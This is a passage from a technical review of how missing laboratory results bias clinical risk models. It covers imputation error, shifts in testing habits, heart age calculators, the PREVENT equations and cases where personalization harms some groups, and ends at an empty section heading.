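Hospital records offer far more data, but they contain results only for the patients whom doctors chose to test. *Cost-optimal Sequential Testing via Doubly Robust Q-learning* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by weighting. If only one in five similar patients had a test, each tested patient counts five times. The paper's method, COST-Q, also predicts how much each test would help, and it works if either the model behind the weights or the model behind the predictions is right. Both corrections assume that doctors decide on tests using only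 recorded information, which is not the case when a doctor skips a lactate test because the patient looks well.

Zhou and colleagues tested COST-Q on 743 men with suspected prostate cancer. All of them had a blood test, a urine test and a biopsy, and the researchers hid some results to imitate ordinary care. The table gives results for a test group of 222 men and puts the cost of testing on the same scale as prediction error.

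| Policy | Prediction error | Cost of tests | Total | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test nobody | 0.470 | 0 | 0.470 | 0.63 |
| COST-Q | 0.393 | 0.029 | 0.421 | 0.85 |
| Test everybody | 0.392 | 0.036 | 0.428 | 0.81 |

COST-Q matched the prediction error of testing everybody at about 80% of the cost. It selected at least one test for every man: the blood test alone for 33%, the urine test alone for 26% and both for 41%. In this group, it therefore made sense to require a test, but not the same one for everyone.

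The trial's design favoured COST-Q because the researchers hid results using only recorded information, which made the method's main assumption true. An ordinary logistic regression fitted to the complete data also had a lower total cost than COST-Q, even with the cost of both tests included.

Sometimes the order of tests is obvious, and the software only has to decide when to stop testing. *COINS* (2026) does this for a group of skin diseases that all cause redness and scaling. If the clinical examination leaves only one candidate disease, the method gives that diagnosis. Otherwise, the patient goes on to a biopsy.

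### Models that learn to avoid missing results

A developer can also reduce the number of refusals by building a model that seldom needs a result the patient lacks. Stempfle, Matsson and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values*, train models to minimize:

prediction error + α × share of patients for whom the model needs a missing value

A larger α makes the model avoid missing values more strongly.

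They illustrate this with two decision trees for diagnosing cognitive impairment. An ordinary tree begins with the size of the hippocampus on an MRI scan, which is missing for 77% of patients, and has an AUC of 0.74. The other tree begins with a short memory and thinking test and requires the scan only for patients who score badly, all of whom have had the scan. Its AUC is 0.73, and it never needs a missing value.

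In data on 1,337 people with suspected dementia, an ordinary random forest needed at least one missing value for 66% of patients. A random forest trained to avoid missing values needed one for 3% of patients, and its AUC was 0.78, compared with 0.75 for the ordinary forest. Linear models are less able to avoid missing values because they use the same inputs for everyone. Training a linear model to avoid them reduced the share of patients with a needed value missing from 64% to 12%, but the AUC fell from 0.72 to 0.68.

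The approach works best when doctors order tests according to rules that the model can learn from the record. It helps little when results are missing by chance or for reasons that aren't recorded. If a patient still lacks a result required by the tree, Stempfle and colleagues suggest stopping there and giving the prediction for the group the patient has reached.

### Patients who never get the test

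Refusing to give an estimate assumes that the patient can get the test. In *The coverage gap in PREVENT*, Harris and colleagues argue that many Americans can't, and that they are often the people who most need a risk estimate. They cite these figures:

- In the Duke records that Hong's team used, 52% of cholesterol and other lipid values were missing.
- At the University of Pennsylvania, more than 90% of adults with documented stimulant use had no lipid results.
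- Among low-income adults in states that had not expanded Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, 72.6% of uninsured people received the cholesterol monitoring they needed, compared with 93.7% of insured people.

PREVENT also tends to be least accurate for disadvantaged groups. At Duke, calibration was worst for patients on Medicaid and those from the most deprived neighbourhoods. Another study found that the equations underestimated risk by 46% among Black adults aged 30 to 39. Missing tests are not necessarily the cause of these errors. Harris and colleagues point out that the billing and health records behind most of PREVENT's development data may omit heart attacks and strokes in the same groups.

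A missing score matters more now that three American guidelines use PREVENT, for blood pressure, cholesterol, and linked heart, kidney and metabolic disease. According to the commentary *The 2026 ACC/AHA Dyslipidemia Guideline*, the cholesterol guideline classes a ten-year risk of heart attack and stroke below 3% as low, 3% to 5% as borderline, 5% to 10% as intermediate, and 10% or more as high. Without a score, doctors can't place a patient in any of these bands or compare the patient's risk with the 7.5% threshold for certain diabetes drugs. It is less clear how much the patient loses, because no prospective study has established the best treatment thresholds for PREVENT, according to MDCalc.

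Harris and colleagues propose a second model that needs no laboratory tests. It would use age, sex, blood pressure, body mass index, smoking, diabetes and medication, and perhaps a flag for whether laboratory results exist. Hospital software would switch to it automatically when results were missing.

They insist that developers fit the model to all eligible patients, tested or not, as Cleary and colleagues did for their kidney equation without urine albumin. A fallback model fitted only to people with laboratory results would repeat, in the clinic, the error of the 26% model. They also want separate calibration figures for patients who lack a required result, and for groups defined by race, insurance and neighbourhood deprivation.

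They acknowledge that a model without laboratory tests may underestimate the risk of someone with undiagnosed high cholesterol or kidney disease. They argue that the alternative is often no estimate at all, and that nobody has shown that a laboratory-based model would do much better in these populations. So far, they have built a model without laboratory tests only for people who use cocaine or methamphetamine, and it still needs testing on outside data. They suggest developing the general version from national health records, which could miss heart attacks and strokes just as PREVENT's data may have.

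One reply is that health systems should test more people, which would let doctors use PREVENT and also uncover high cholesterol and kidney disease that need treatment. Harris and colleagues support wider testing, but say this has been the default strategy for decades and the gaps remain. A blood test can require another appointment, transport, time off work, childcare and a fee.

The new score would mainly help decide who needs tests or follow-up first. It could not replace the tests, because a doctor should not start a patient on an ACE inhibitor, a common blood pressure drug, without checking creatinine and potassium.

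The burden of getting tested also complicates the choice of the next test. In the clinic, the test was worth doing if its burden was less than a third of the burden of an unnecessary referral. It might not be worth doing for a patient who would lose a day's pay. Software that counted the lost pay would recommend fewer tests to poorer patients and could widen the gap that Harris and colleagues describe, but if it ignored the lost pay, it would recommend tests that some of them can't get. Zhou and colleagues treat the cost of each test as fixed and leave costs that vary between patients to future work.

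## Whether the reason for a missing test stays the same

Every method that gives an estimate without the test relies on an assumption about why doctors skip it. Imputation works if untested patients would have had results like those of tested patients whose other inputs match. Flags and pattern submodels don't need that assumption, but they require that doctors keep skipping the test for the same kinds of patients after the tool's release.

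### Do untested patients resemble tested ones?

Delord (2026), in *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability*, distinguishes two ways doctors choose whom to test. On the internal route, they use facts that are also inputs to the model. On the external route, they respond to something the model leaves out, such as how ill the patient looks.

The internal route is harmless. In another hypothetical clinic with 1,000 patients, the model uses fever and an optional test. Of the 500 patients with a fever, 24% have the disease, compared with 4% of the 500 without one. Doctors test 350 of the patients with a fever and 50 of the others, choosing at random within each group. The disease is then present in 21.5% of tested patients and 9% of untested ones. But among patients with the same fever status, the risk is the same whether or not they were tested: 24% with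 a fever and 4% without. A model that includes fever therefore gives the right risk for both tested and untested patients, however strongly doctors favour testing those with a fever.

The external route can bias a model's risk estimates. Suppose that, among patients with a fever, doctors prefer to test those who look pale, and the model has no input for pallor. The tested patients with a fever are then sicker than the untested ones, so a model fitted to the tested patients overestimates the risk for the untested ones.

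Let X stand for the inputs that every patient has, and let S be 1 if a doctor ordered the optional test and 0 otherwise. The error from treating tested patients as typical is:

gap = Pr(Y | X, S = 1) − Pr(Y | X)

If a given test result means the same thing in tested and untested patients, this gap can arise only when tested and untested patients with the same X differ in their results and the result also helps predict the disease even after X is known.

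### Imputation keeps the whole error

An imputer uses data from tested patients with the same X to generate plausible results for an untested patient. The software then applies a model that developers also fitted to tested patients. The untested patient's estimated risk, averaged over the plausible results, is therefore the average risk of tested patients with the same X.

For untested patients, the error is therefore Pr(Y | X, S = 1) − Pr(Y | X, S = 0). Tested patients need no imputation, so their error from this source is zero. If π is the share of patients with those inputs who get the test, the average error over everyone is:

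(1 − π) × [Pr(Y | X, S = 1) − Pr(Y | X, S = 0)] = Pr(Y | X, S = 1) − Pr(Y | X)

The right-hand side is the gap defined above, so imputation passes on all of it. In the original thousand-patient clinic, the test is the only input, and the gap is 26% − 14% = 12 percentage points. Doctors leave 60% of patients untested, and the error among those patients is 26% − 6% = 20 points, so the left-hand side is also 0.6 × 20 = 12 points.

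A hospital can use this result to measure the imputation error without the missing results, as long as it knows which untested patients had the disease. It fits a model to its tested patients, leaving out the optional test as a predictor, and applies that model to the untested patients. It then compares their average predicted risk with their observed frequency of disease.

Delord checked the result on 1,000 simulated datasets of 2,000 patients for each scenario. About half of the patients had the test. When doctors used only the model's inputs to choose whom to test, the average error was at most about 0.1 percentage points. When they based the choice only on a sign outside the model, the error was about 5 percentage points for a yes-or-no outcome.

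In one scenario of the simulation with an informative test, even perfect imputation would have left about half of the error among untested patients. The error was 5.25 points, and using the patients' true results, which are known in a simulation, reduced it to 2.79 points. The rest remained because the test captured only part of the illness that had prompted doctors to order it.

### Lactate in intensive care

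Delord tried the method on public records of 11,362 intensive care stays. Doctors measured lactate during the first 24 hours of 50.6% of the stays. Lactate rises when tissues get too little blood. In-hospital mortality was 18.4% among patients with a lactate result and 10.3% among those without one.

The model's other inputs (age, sex, type of unit, heart rate, level of consciousness and four common blood tests) were available for nearly everyone. When Delord fitted a model with these inputs to the tested patients and applied it to the untested ones, it predicted 12.3% mortality. The inputs therefore explained about 6 of the 8 points of difference in mortality between the two groups. The model overestimated mortality in the untested group by the remaining 2 points (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 3.17). Filling in lactate with 500 plausible values per patient gave almost the same error, 2.00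 points, which made the predictions for untested patients nearly a fifth too high.

Delord proposes four checks that a hospital can run on its own records:

- **Do doctors' orders depend on the model's inputs?** In these data they did, but this is harmless by itself.
- **Do orders also depend on other recorded signs, once the inputs are held constant?** They did. Staff had put 78% of tested patients on a ventilator, compared with 44% of untested ones, and had taken arterial blood samples from 92% and 53%.
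- **Does the result add information about the outcome?** Among tested patients, each unit of lactate on a logarithmic scale multiplied the odds of death by 1.65.
- **Does a model fitted to tested patients predict the right number of outcomes in untested ones?** It predicted too many.

Comparing predicted and observed outcomes is the most useful, because it measures the error directly. Someone looking for other signs can find only those that were recorded.

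The comparison is easier for deaths in hospital than for diagnoses. If only a biopsy can confirm a cancer, and doctors seldom biopsy untested patients, some patients recorded as healthy will have undiagnosed cancer. The observed frequency of cancer will be too low, and the imputation error will look larger than it is.

A hospital could add the ventilator and the arterial samples to the imputer, much as Nijman's team improved theirs by adding data that the risk model did not use. Delord replies that this amounts to developing a new model, which needs its own validation and may have the same problem if staff record the extra data selectively.

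Delord recommends recalibrating the predictions separately for tested and untested patients, since a single correction for everyone can't fix an error confined to one group. In the clinic, this would lower the imputed 26% to the correct 6%. But the corrected figure is a missingness-conditional risk, so it depends on doctors' habits, as a flag does.

Leaving out patients with missing results creates a similar problem. *Prognostic value of 48-h reassessment of a laboratory-derived frailty index* tested a model for intensive care patients with sepsis, using an index built from laboratory results. In the outside hospital, only 328 of 722 eligible patients entered the main analysis, and most of the others were excluded because they had too few results. The included patients had worse organ failure, higher lactate and higher mortality than those excluded, so the accuracy figures apply to the sicker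 patients in the unit.

### When the two target risks agree

The missingness-unconditional and missingness-conditional risks are equal for every patient when the missingness pattern is unrelated to the disease among patients with the same recorded values. Catoire and colleagues call this non-informative missingness.

They also give a weaker condition, non-informative complete observation, which applies only to patients with no missing inputs. If it holds, the two risks are equal for those patients but may differ for other patients.

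The clinic fails the stronger condition, because untested patients have a 6% risk, compared with 14% for all patients. It meets the weaker condition, because each result carries the same risk in tested and untested patients.

The risks may differ even when data are "missing at random". The standard definition counts the outcome among the recorded data, so results can be missing at random even if their absence depends on whether the patient has the disease. Multiple imputation can then recover the relation between the inputs and the disease, but a blank field still contains information about the patient.

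The missingness-conditional risk is easier to estimate because the data include the outcomes of patients with each pattern of missing results. For a patient with a known result, the missingness-unconditional risk also depends on people who would have had the same result but never took the test, and nobody can identify them. In simulations by Catoire and colleagues, multiple imputation without flags estimated neither target risk correctly in two of five scenarios.

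They also compared three methods on the Bordeaux trauma records, predicting each patient's outcome with a model fitted to the other 677 patients. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, for which lower is better.

| Patients | Number | Pattern submodels | Multiple imputation | Multiple imputation with flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
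| All | 678 | 0.165 | 0.228 | 0.299 |
| Nothing missing | 424 | 0.129 | 0.229 | 0.298 |
| Only oxygen missing | 93 | 0.227 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
| Oxygen and clotting disorder missing | 15 | 0.343 | 0.236 | 0.238 |

Pattern submodels performed best overall but did worse than imputation when only 15 patients shared a pattern, as expected with so little data. Catoire and colleagues interpret the overall result as a sign that the missingness patterns are informative.

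The evidence is weaker than it looks. Predicting the average risk of 21.7% for every patient would score 0.217 × 0.783 = 0.170, so the submodels barely beat a constant prediction, and both imputation methods did much worse than it. Catoire and colleagues suggest that the model with flags needed interaction terms. But even a logistic regression without them should get the average risk roughly right, and the imputation methods also did badly for the 424 patients with no missing values. Poor calibration in the two imputation models, whatever its cause, probably explains more of the difference from the submodels than the missing data do.

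### When the reasons change after release

Missingness shift is a change, between development and use, in who lacks a test and why. Suppose the clinic puts its tool on a website, and the same 1,000 people use it before any doctor has tested them. The disease and the test are unchanged, but now everyone lacks a result. A model with a missing-test flag still gives each person a 6% risk, although their average risk is 14%. It therefore predicts 60 cases when there are 140, and with a 10% referral threshold the clinic would refer nobody.

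The size of the error depends on r, the share of people with a blank field who would have tested positive:

risk for a blank field = r × 50% + (1 − r) × 2% = 2% + 48% × r

A missing result can also come to indicate a lower risk of disease. Suppose doctors at the clinic start to order the test more freely and leave only 310 patients untested. Of these, 10 would have tested positive and 11 have the disease.

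| Who has a blank field | Would test positive | Correct risk | Model with a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 600 patients left out during development | 8.3% | 6% | 6% |
| All 1,000 people, before any testing | 25% | 14% | 6% |
| The 310 patients left out under wider testing | 3.2% | 3.5% | 6% |

Imputing from the originally tested patients gives 26%, which is wrong in every row. A model that leaves out the test and is fitted to all 1,000 patients gives 14%, which is right for the website but too high for patients doctors chose not to test.

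Catoire and colleagues describe this as a trade-off. A good estimate of the missingness-unconditional risk stays the same when doctors' habits change, but it is less accurate than an estimate of the missingness-conditional risk if those habits don't change. They did not test how much a change in habits would harm any of the methods.

### A warning score that fell as its data aged

In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) found a related problem in BEACON, an early-warning model in use in the intensive care unit of the University Hospital of Bern. Every five minutes, BEACON updates its estimates of each patient's risk of circulatory and respiratory failure from bedside measurements and laboratory results. The researchers logged 223,840 of these updates for 212 patients in MedLog, a standard format they had designed for recording each use of a medical AI system.

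Noori and colleagues examined records from the eight hours before a patient's circulation failed. The average predicted risk was 0.18 when the latest lactate result was less than 2 hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. They conclude that BEACON partly uses recent laboratory orders as a sign that doctors are worried. A falling score may therefore reassure a doctor when the data are old and the patient has not improved.

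These records came from 72 patients, and different patients may have contributed to the two averages. Patients who went longest without a lactate test may also have had better vital signs, which would account for some of the difference. Even so, the average score was close to zero shortly before their circulation failed.

Before releasing the model, its developers checked for this effect by resampling their test data as if staff took measurements at regular intervals. They found only a minor problem. But they had excluded moments when blood pressure or lactate was missing, because they could not tell whether the patient's circulation was failing. The check therefore left out the periods when laboratory data were most likely to be old.

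BEACON may also change the testing habits it depends on. Doctors ordered a lactate test within four hours of 74% of alarms, compared with 60% of randomly chosen moments without one. After adjustment for the time since the last test, the rate of testing after an alarm was 1.84 times the usual rate (95% confidence interval 1.29 to 2.62). The alarms may have prompted the tests, or doctors may have independently noticed the same deterioration that triggered the alarms. The log comes from a trial in which parts of the unit alternate between periods with and without alerts, so comparing testing rates across those periods could help distinguish these explanations.

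If alarms prompt tests, a missing lactate result will increasingly mean that BEACON raised no alarm. A developer who retrained BEACON on those records would be training it partly on the effects of its earlier predictions.

### How quickly testing habits change

Canadian kidney data show that the share of people with a test can change a lot within a few years. Sood, Dixon and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Validation of a Canadian Prediction Equation for Incident CKD*, used the records of 413,948 adults in Manitoba to predict chronic kidney disease. They developed one equation for people with a urine albumin result from the previous year and another for people without one. Their counts by year of entry to the study give the share with a result:

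| Year of entry | People | With a urine albumin result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 39,342 | 1,528 | 3.9% |
| 2008 | 31,597 | 1,653 | 5.2% |
| 2010 | 29,369 | 1,530 | 5.2% |
| 2012 | 38,953 | 1,598 | 4.1% |
| 2014 | 50,839 | 6,197 | 12.2% |
| 2016 | 43,444 | 4,131 | 9.5% |

The share roughly tripled between 2006 and 2014. The 2006 figure may be too low, because the study's data began in April of that year and researchers counted only results from the preceding 12 months. But the share was still 4.1% in 2012, so nearly all of the rise happened between 2012 and 2014.

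Doctors' habits may not explain the whole jump. Each person entered the study only once, at their first qualifying blood test, so people who entered in 2014 may differ from those who entered in 2006. A change in which laboratories supplied data could also cause such a jump. An administrative change can still affect a model as much as a medical one, because both change whose results are missing.

The rise probably matters less for the equation without urine albumin. In 2012, 96% of people had no result, so their average risk could hardly differ from the average for everyone. The average risk of the small tested group could change much more. More than half of the people with a result entered between 2014 and 2016, so the equation with urine albumin mostly reflects testing in those years.

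Tested people were also sicker. Of those tested, 48.5% had diabetes, compared with 11.5% of the whole group, and 70% had hypertension, compared with 40%. Both conditions are inputs to the equations, so selecting people for testing because of them follows the internal route and should do no harm. However, a doctor's other reasons for ordering the test might do harm.

### Models designed for changing habits

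One precaution is to leave testing patterns out of the model. Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, tested whether this helps. They use "clinical presence" to mean the pattern of contact between patients and the health system, including which tests staff order and when.

They used records of 31,692 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital and compared weekday with weekend admissions. Staff measured glucose 3.3 times on average in the first day after a weekday admission and 2.5 times after a weekend one. They trained models on weekday patients and applied them to weekend patients. They defined the transfer loss as the difference between each model's C-index and that of the same kind of model trained on weekend patients.

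DeepJoint is a neural network that takes as input the sequence of laboratory results, along with flags and the time between tests. It is trained to predict the patient's survival, when the next tests will happen and which ones staff will order. Learning the testing process explicitly is meant to make the survival prediction less sensitive to small changes in that process.

| Transfer loss for weekend patients | Seven days | Overall |
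|---|---|---|
| DeepJoint | 0.014 | 0.011 |
| Flags and times as ordinary inputs | 0.015 | 0.011 |
| Testing pattern ignored | 0.032 | 0.016 |

Ignoring the testing pattern did not make the model more robust here, and the simpler model with flags did about as well as DeepJoint. But the standard errors were around 0.01, as large as many of the differences. Ignoring the pattern worked well in the opposite direction, from weekend to weekday patients. A method that averaged results by the hour and discarded their timing had an overall transfer loss of 0.004, the same as DeepJoint, compared with 0.013 for the flag model.

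The experiment also tested only a mild missingness shift. All the patients had each of the 21 laboratory tests at least once in the first day, so the models were tested on changes in timing and frequency, not on tests that nobody ordered. The transfer results measure only how well the models rank patients by risk, so they would not reveal an error like the clinic's error with the website, where everyone gets the same wrong risk. Jeanselme and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical argument for DeepJoint covers only very small changes in the testing process.

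A larger study found that testing patterns generalize poorly from one hospital to many. Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, trained models on 7,762 intensive care patients from a single hospital. One version used the latest measurements and their trends over 48 hours, and another added when and how often staff took the measurements. Pike compared the two by log loss, a measure of error that penalizes confident wrong predictions most heavily.

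Adding the testing pattern to the model reduced the log loss by 0.0056, from 0.2843 to 0.2787, among later patients at the same hospital. Among 43,878 patients at 204 other hospitals, it increased the log loss by 0.0011, a difference that chance could explain. The pattern helped at 48% of those hospitals, close to the half expected by chance. Adding trends in the measurements themselves reduced the log loss more consistently, by about 0.014 in both settings.

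Training on many hospitals worked better. When Pike trained the models on the multi-hospital data instead, the testing pattern improved predictions at the single hospital, even after Pike cut the training set to 7,762 patients. The variety of hospitals therefore seems to matter more than the number of patients, perhaps because a model trained on many hospitals' testing habits can't rely on the peculiarities of one hospital.

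Retraining is another remedy. When Pike removed measurements to imitate a hospital that records less, the advantage of using the testing pattern disappeared. Retraining the models on equally sparse records restored it. A hospital can do this only once it has outcomes from patients treated under the new conditions. Those outcomes take days to collect for deaths in intensive care but ten years for ten-year cardiovascular risk.

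The two studies support using testing patterns in a hospital that can monitor and retrain its own model. They give much less support for applying one hospital's flags at hundreds of others or on a public website where no doctor has decided which tests to leave out.

### How to find out for a particular tool

A hospital can learn what its missing results would have been by testing some of the patients doctors would normally leave untested. The clinic could test 100 of its 600 untested patients, chosen at random. About 8 would test positive, giving a 95% confidence interval for r of roughly 4% to 15%. By the formula above, the risk for a blank field would then lie between 4% and 9%. This range excludes both 14% and 26%, and it would place these patients below the referral threshold.

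A sample of 100 is too small to show whether a positive result means the same thing in untested patients, because only about 4 of the 8 would have the disease. Testing everyone for a limited period would provide more data. If doctors first recorded whether they would have ordered the test, the clinic could compare the patients they would and wouldn't have tested, and fill in the rows of the original table that the developer couldn't see. Testing everyone is feasible for a cheap blood test but much harder to justify for an invasive or risky test.

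An easier but less reliable check is to use changes in testing that already occur. Jeanselme and colleagues recommend comparing weekdays with weekends, and plan to study the yearly arrival of new doctors. But the patients may differ as well as the testing. In the study's data, 15.2% of weekend patients died, compared with 12.7% of weekday patients.

After release, the hospital needs to log, for each estimate, which inputs were missing, how old the others were and what happened to the patient. The MedLog format has fields for inputs, outputs, outcomes and users' feedback. In Bern, the researchers also calculated the time since each laboratory measurement and the time until the next one. Without that information, they could not have linked BEACON's falling scores to old data.

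Such a log shows who lacks a test but not necessarily why. Software could prompt the doctor to choose a reason, such as "not needed", "result pending" or "patient declined". A website could prompt its users too, although someone deliberately withholding a result may not give the real reason.

The hospital can track the share of blank fields without waiting for outcomes, so a change in that share gives an early warning. When the clinic's tool moves to the website, the share jumps from 60% to 100% on the first day. But the reasons for missing tests can change while the share stays the same. If a laboratory closure left 600 of the 1,000 patients untested by chance, 60% of the fields would still be blank and the model would still assign each of those patients a 6% risk. About 84 of them would have the disease, instead of the 36 expected at that risk, and the clinic would discover this only by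 following up the patients or testing a random sample.

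## What changes when users choose which results to enter

On a public calculator, users decide which fields to fill in, and they can add or delete a result and watch the estimate change.

### How far a heart age moves

These changes can be large, as with the Heart Age tool, which Unilever launched in 2009 to promote its Flora and Becel margarines. The tool estimates a user's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, then converts it into the age at which a person with normal risk factors would have the same risk. For example, a 40-year-old man with a 10% risk gets a heart age of 55, because that is the risk of a 55-year-old man with normal risk factors.

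The full algorithm uses total cholesterol, HDL (the "good" cholesterol) and systolic blood pressure (the higher number in a reading). Five reduced algorithms are for users who lack some of these values, and four of them use body mass index.

Neufingerl (2014), in *Web-Based Self-Assessment Health Tools*, analysed 2,744,091 first-time users from 13 countries. Most could not use the full algorithm because 77% gave no valid total cholesterol, 93% no HDL and 47% no blood pressure. But 173,397 people gave all three, so Neufingerl could run all six algorithms on each of them and compare the outputs.

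| Measurements used | Average rise in heart age, compared with the full algorithm |
|---|---|
| Total cholesterol and HDL | 2.1 years |
| Total cholesterol, blood pressure and body mass index | 2.2 years |
| Blood pressure and body mass index | 3.0 years |
| Total cholesterol and body mass index | 3.9 years |
| Body mass index alone | 4.5 years |

The rise was larger for women than for men with every reduced algorithm except the one using blood pressure and body mass index, where the sexes did not differ. It grew with age and shrank as the user's risk increased. Neufingerl attributes the smaller rise at higher risk to a cap that keeps a heart age within 15 years of the user's real age, so both algorithms give the same result once they reach it.

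Leaving out a result should not by itself raise the average estimate. In the thousand-patient clinic, half the tested patients have a risk of 50% once the result is known, and the other half have a risk of 2%. Their average risk is 26%, the same as with the result deleted. A consistent rise of several years suggests that the reduced algorithms fit these users badly, or that converting risks into years distorts the comparison.

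HDL may account for part of the difference. The full algorithm uses 45 mg/dl as the normal value, and these users averaged 59, which lowers their heart ages. Versions without HDL leave out that reduction. But this doesn't explain the extra 2.1 years when only blood pressure is missing. The algorithms that include total cholesterol but not HDL also use 200 mg/dl as the normal total cholesterol instead of 180. That doesn't explain the extra years either, because it makes the comparison person less healthy, which should lower heart ages.

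Neufingerl, a Unilever employee, calls the rise an overestimate. This assumes that the full algorithm is right. That is plausible because the algorithm uses more information, but the study did not follow users to see who had a heart attack or stroke.

### Who knows their numbers

The people who entered all three values were older than users overall, with an average age of 53 compared with 43. A smaller share smoked (12% compared with 23%), and a larger share had diabetes (7% compared with 3%).

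After adjustment for age, sex and country, smokers had 29% to 48% lower odds of knowing each value. People with diabetes had 47% to 74% higher odds, probably because they see doctors more often. People with a family history of heart disease were also more likely to know their values. Men were more likely than women to know their HDL but less likely to know their blood pressure.

The rise of 2.1 to 4.5 years may therefore not apply to a smoker who has never had a cholesterol test. If that person's unknown values are worse than average, the higher heart age from a reduced algorithm could be closer to the truth.

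Heart ages exceeded real ages by 4.0 years on average among all users, but by only 1.2 years among those with complete values. Some of that gap may come from the reduced algorithms rather than users' health. Neufingerl is cautious about the finding that people with older hearts were less likely to know their values, since not knowing them can itself raise the estimated heart age.

The English National Health Service (NHS) put its own heart age tool online in February 2015. It uses the QRISK algorithm and fills in national averages for unknown cholesterol and blood pressure. Patel, Lagord and colleagues (2016), in *Online self-assessment of cardiovascular risk*, studied the 575,782 people who received a heart age in the first five months. For a subset of 138,252, they could see which values users had entered. Of these users, 78.8% gave no cholesterol value, 49.5% gave no blood pressure, and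 19% gave both.

Younger users were less likely to enter their results. Among those under 40, 11% entered a cholesterol value and 35% a blood pressure, compared with 31% and 73% of those over 75. About 130,000 people abandoned the tool at the page asking for these values. But a similar number left at the next page, which asked about medical conditions, so the request for values may not have been the reason.

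The tool gave 79% of users a heart age above their real age. It compares each user with someone whose risk factors are optimal, including a blood pressure of 120. If the national average it uses for missing values is worse than optimal, a healthy user who leaves those values blank gets a higher heart age than their real values would give.

Studying only users who agree to follow-up can make missing data look less common than it is in ordinary use. In Australia, Bonner, Raffoul and colleagues (2020), in *Experiences of a National Web-Based Heart Age Calculator for Cardiovascular Disease Prevention*, found that 49% of 361,044 anonymous users knew their blood pressure and 16% knew their cholesterol. Among the 30,279 who gave an email address to receive a report, the figures were 67% and 41%.

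### Adding two tests to PREVENT

*Comparison of Cardiovascular Disease Risk Estimates Using Enhanced PREVENT Equations* (Wilson, Sussman and colleagues, 2026) calculated PREVENT risks with and without HbA1c and urine albumin for 8,293 participants in a US national health survey. The two ten-year estimates were within 5 percentage points of each other for 99% of adults without diabetes and 82% of those with it.

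The averages moved much more for people with abnormal results:

| Group | Average risk without the two tests | Average risk with them |
|---|---|---|
| HbA1c of 9% or more | 11.8% | 17.8% |
| Urine albumin of 300 mg/g or more | 23.4% | 36.1% |

Wilson and colleagues conclude that the tests offer little benefit to people without diabetes. But 5 percentage points is a wide margin for someone near a treatment threshold. A patient's estimated risk could rise from 4% to 8%, crossing the 7.5% threshold, and still be among the 99% of estimates that stayed within that margin.

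How much a test result changes a person's predicted risk depends on their other risk factors. Krishnan and colleagues varied the inputs for a hypothetical 50-year-old woman who was otherwise average. Without diabetes, her predicted ten-year risk rose from 0.9% to 4.0% as urine albumin rose from almost nothing to 1,000 mg/g, so no result could bring her to the 7.5% threshold that would support drug treatment. With diabetes and moderately reduced kidney function, her predicted risk was 6.9% at a urine albumin of 15 mg/g and 11.7% at 500 mg/g, so the result could determine whether she reached the threshold.

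### A changed estimate and a better one

A large change in the estimate does not show that the new number is more accurate. It does if both estimates are correct for the information they use. Let p be the risk without the extra result and q the risk with it. The improvement in the Brier score is then:

Brier score of p − Brier score of q = average of (q − p)²

In the clinic, the 400 tested patients have an estimated risk of 26% without the result and either 50% or 2% with it. The result moves every estimate by 24 percentage points, and the Brier score falls by the square of that change (0.24² = 0.0576), from 0.1924 to 0.1348. On average, the further a correct result moves the estimates, the more it improves them.

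Even then, the estimate moves further from the patient's actual disease status for 104 people, though the model makes no mistake. It rises from 26% to 50% for the 100 healthy patients with a positive result, and falls from 26% to 2% for the four diseased patients with a negative result.

The equation fails if q is wrong. A mistyped result or a badly fitted weight can also move the estimate a long way, so a large change does not show that the estimate became more accurate. Researchers need outcome data to check that, and the survey that Wilson and colleagues used did not provide any. *Development and Validation of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* reports improved calibration at very high urine albumin values, which suggests that the higher estimates were also more accurate.

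### Why more data can harm a group

Developers choose a model's weights to reduce the average error over everyone. An extra input can therefore help most people while making predictions worse for some. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, found this when they added age group and sex to a logistic regression that screens for sleep apnoea, a condition in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. These are the error rates for the 1,152 patients used to fit it:

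| Group | Without age and sex | With age and sex |
|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
| Men under 30 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Women 30 to 60 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Men 30 to 60 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Women over 60 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| Men over 60 | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| Everyone | 20.4% | 19.4% |

Young men and older women would have received more accurate predictions from a model without the extra inputs. In a separate test on patients whose data were not used to fit the model, the extra inputs raised the overall error by 1 point and the error for the worst-affected group by almost 10 points.

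A small invented example shows how this happens. Suppose a disease affects all 25 young men and all 25 older women in a dataset, but none of the 24 young women or 27 older men. A model without age or sex has to make the same prediction for everyone, so it predicts "healthy" and makes 50 errors. A model that adds one weight for being young and another for being female identifies all 50 cases, but it applies both weights to young women and wrongly labels all 24 of them as ill. The model makes fewer errors overall, but all of them are now in young women, whom the simpler model always classified correctly. An interaction between age and sex would fix this, if the developer knew to include it and had enough patients to fit it.

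The same can happen with an optional test whose result means different things in different patients. Suriyakumar and colleagues propose that each group should get predictions at least as accurate as a model would give without the extra information, and that no group should be able to get better predictions by reporting another group's value. For a medical test, the first condition means that patients with a given result should not receive a less accurate prediction because they took the test.

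Standard logistic regressions failed at least one condition in four of six clinical datasets when measured by error rate, and in five of six when measured by ranking or calibration. In another model, which predicted deaths among patients with acute kidney injury, men whose recorded race was neither black nor white could have lowered the model's error rate for their group by 5.6 points by reporting a different race.

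Developers often can't check whether every group benefits, because many groups contain too few patients. *When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues, 2025) derives a minimum error rate for tests of whether groups benefit, based on the number of personal inputs, the group sizes and the benefit being tested for. In some real datasets, this minimum was so high that no analysis could reliably show whether every group gained. A developer with such data can claim an average improvement but can't promise each user that entering another result will help.

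### Showing users what a result is worth

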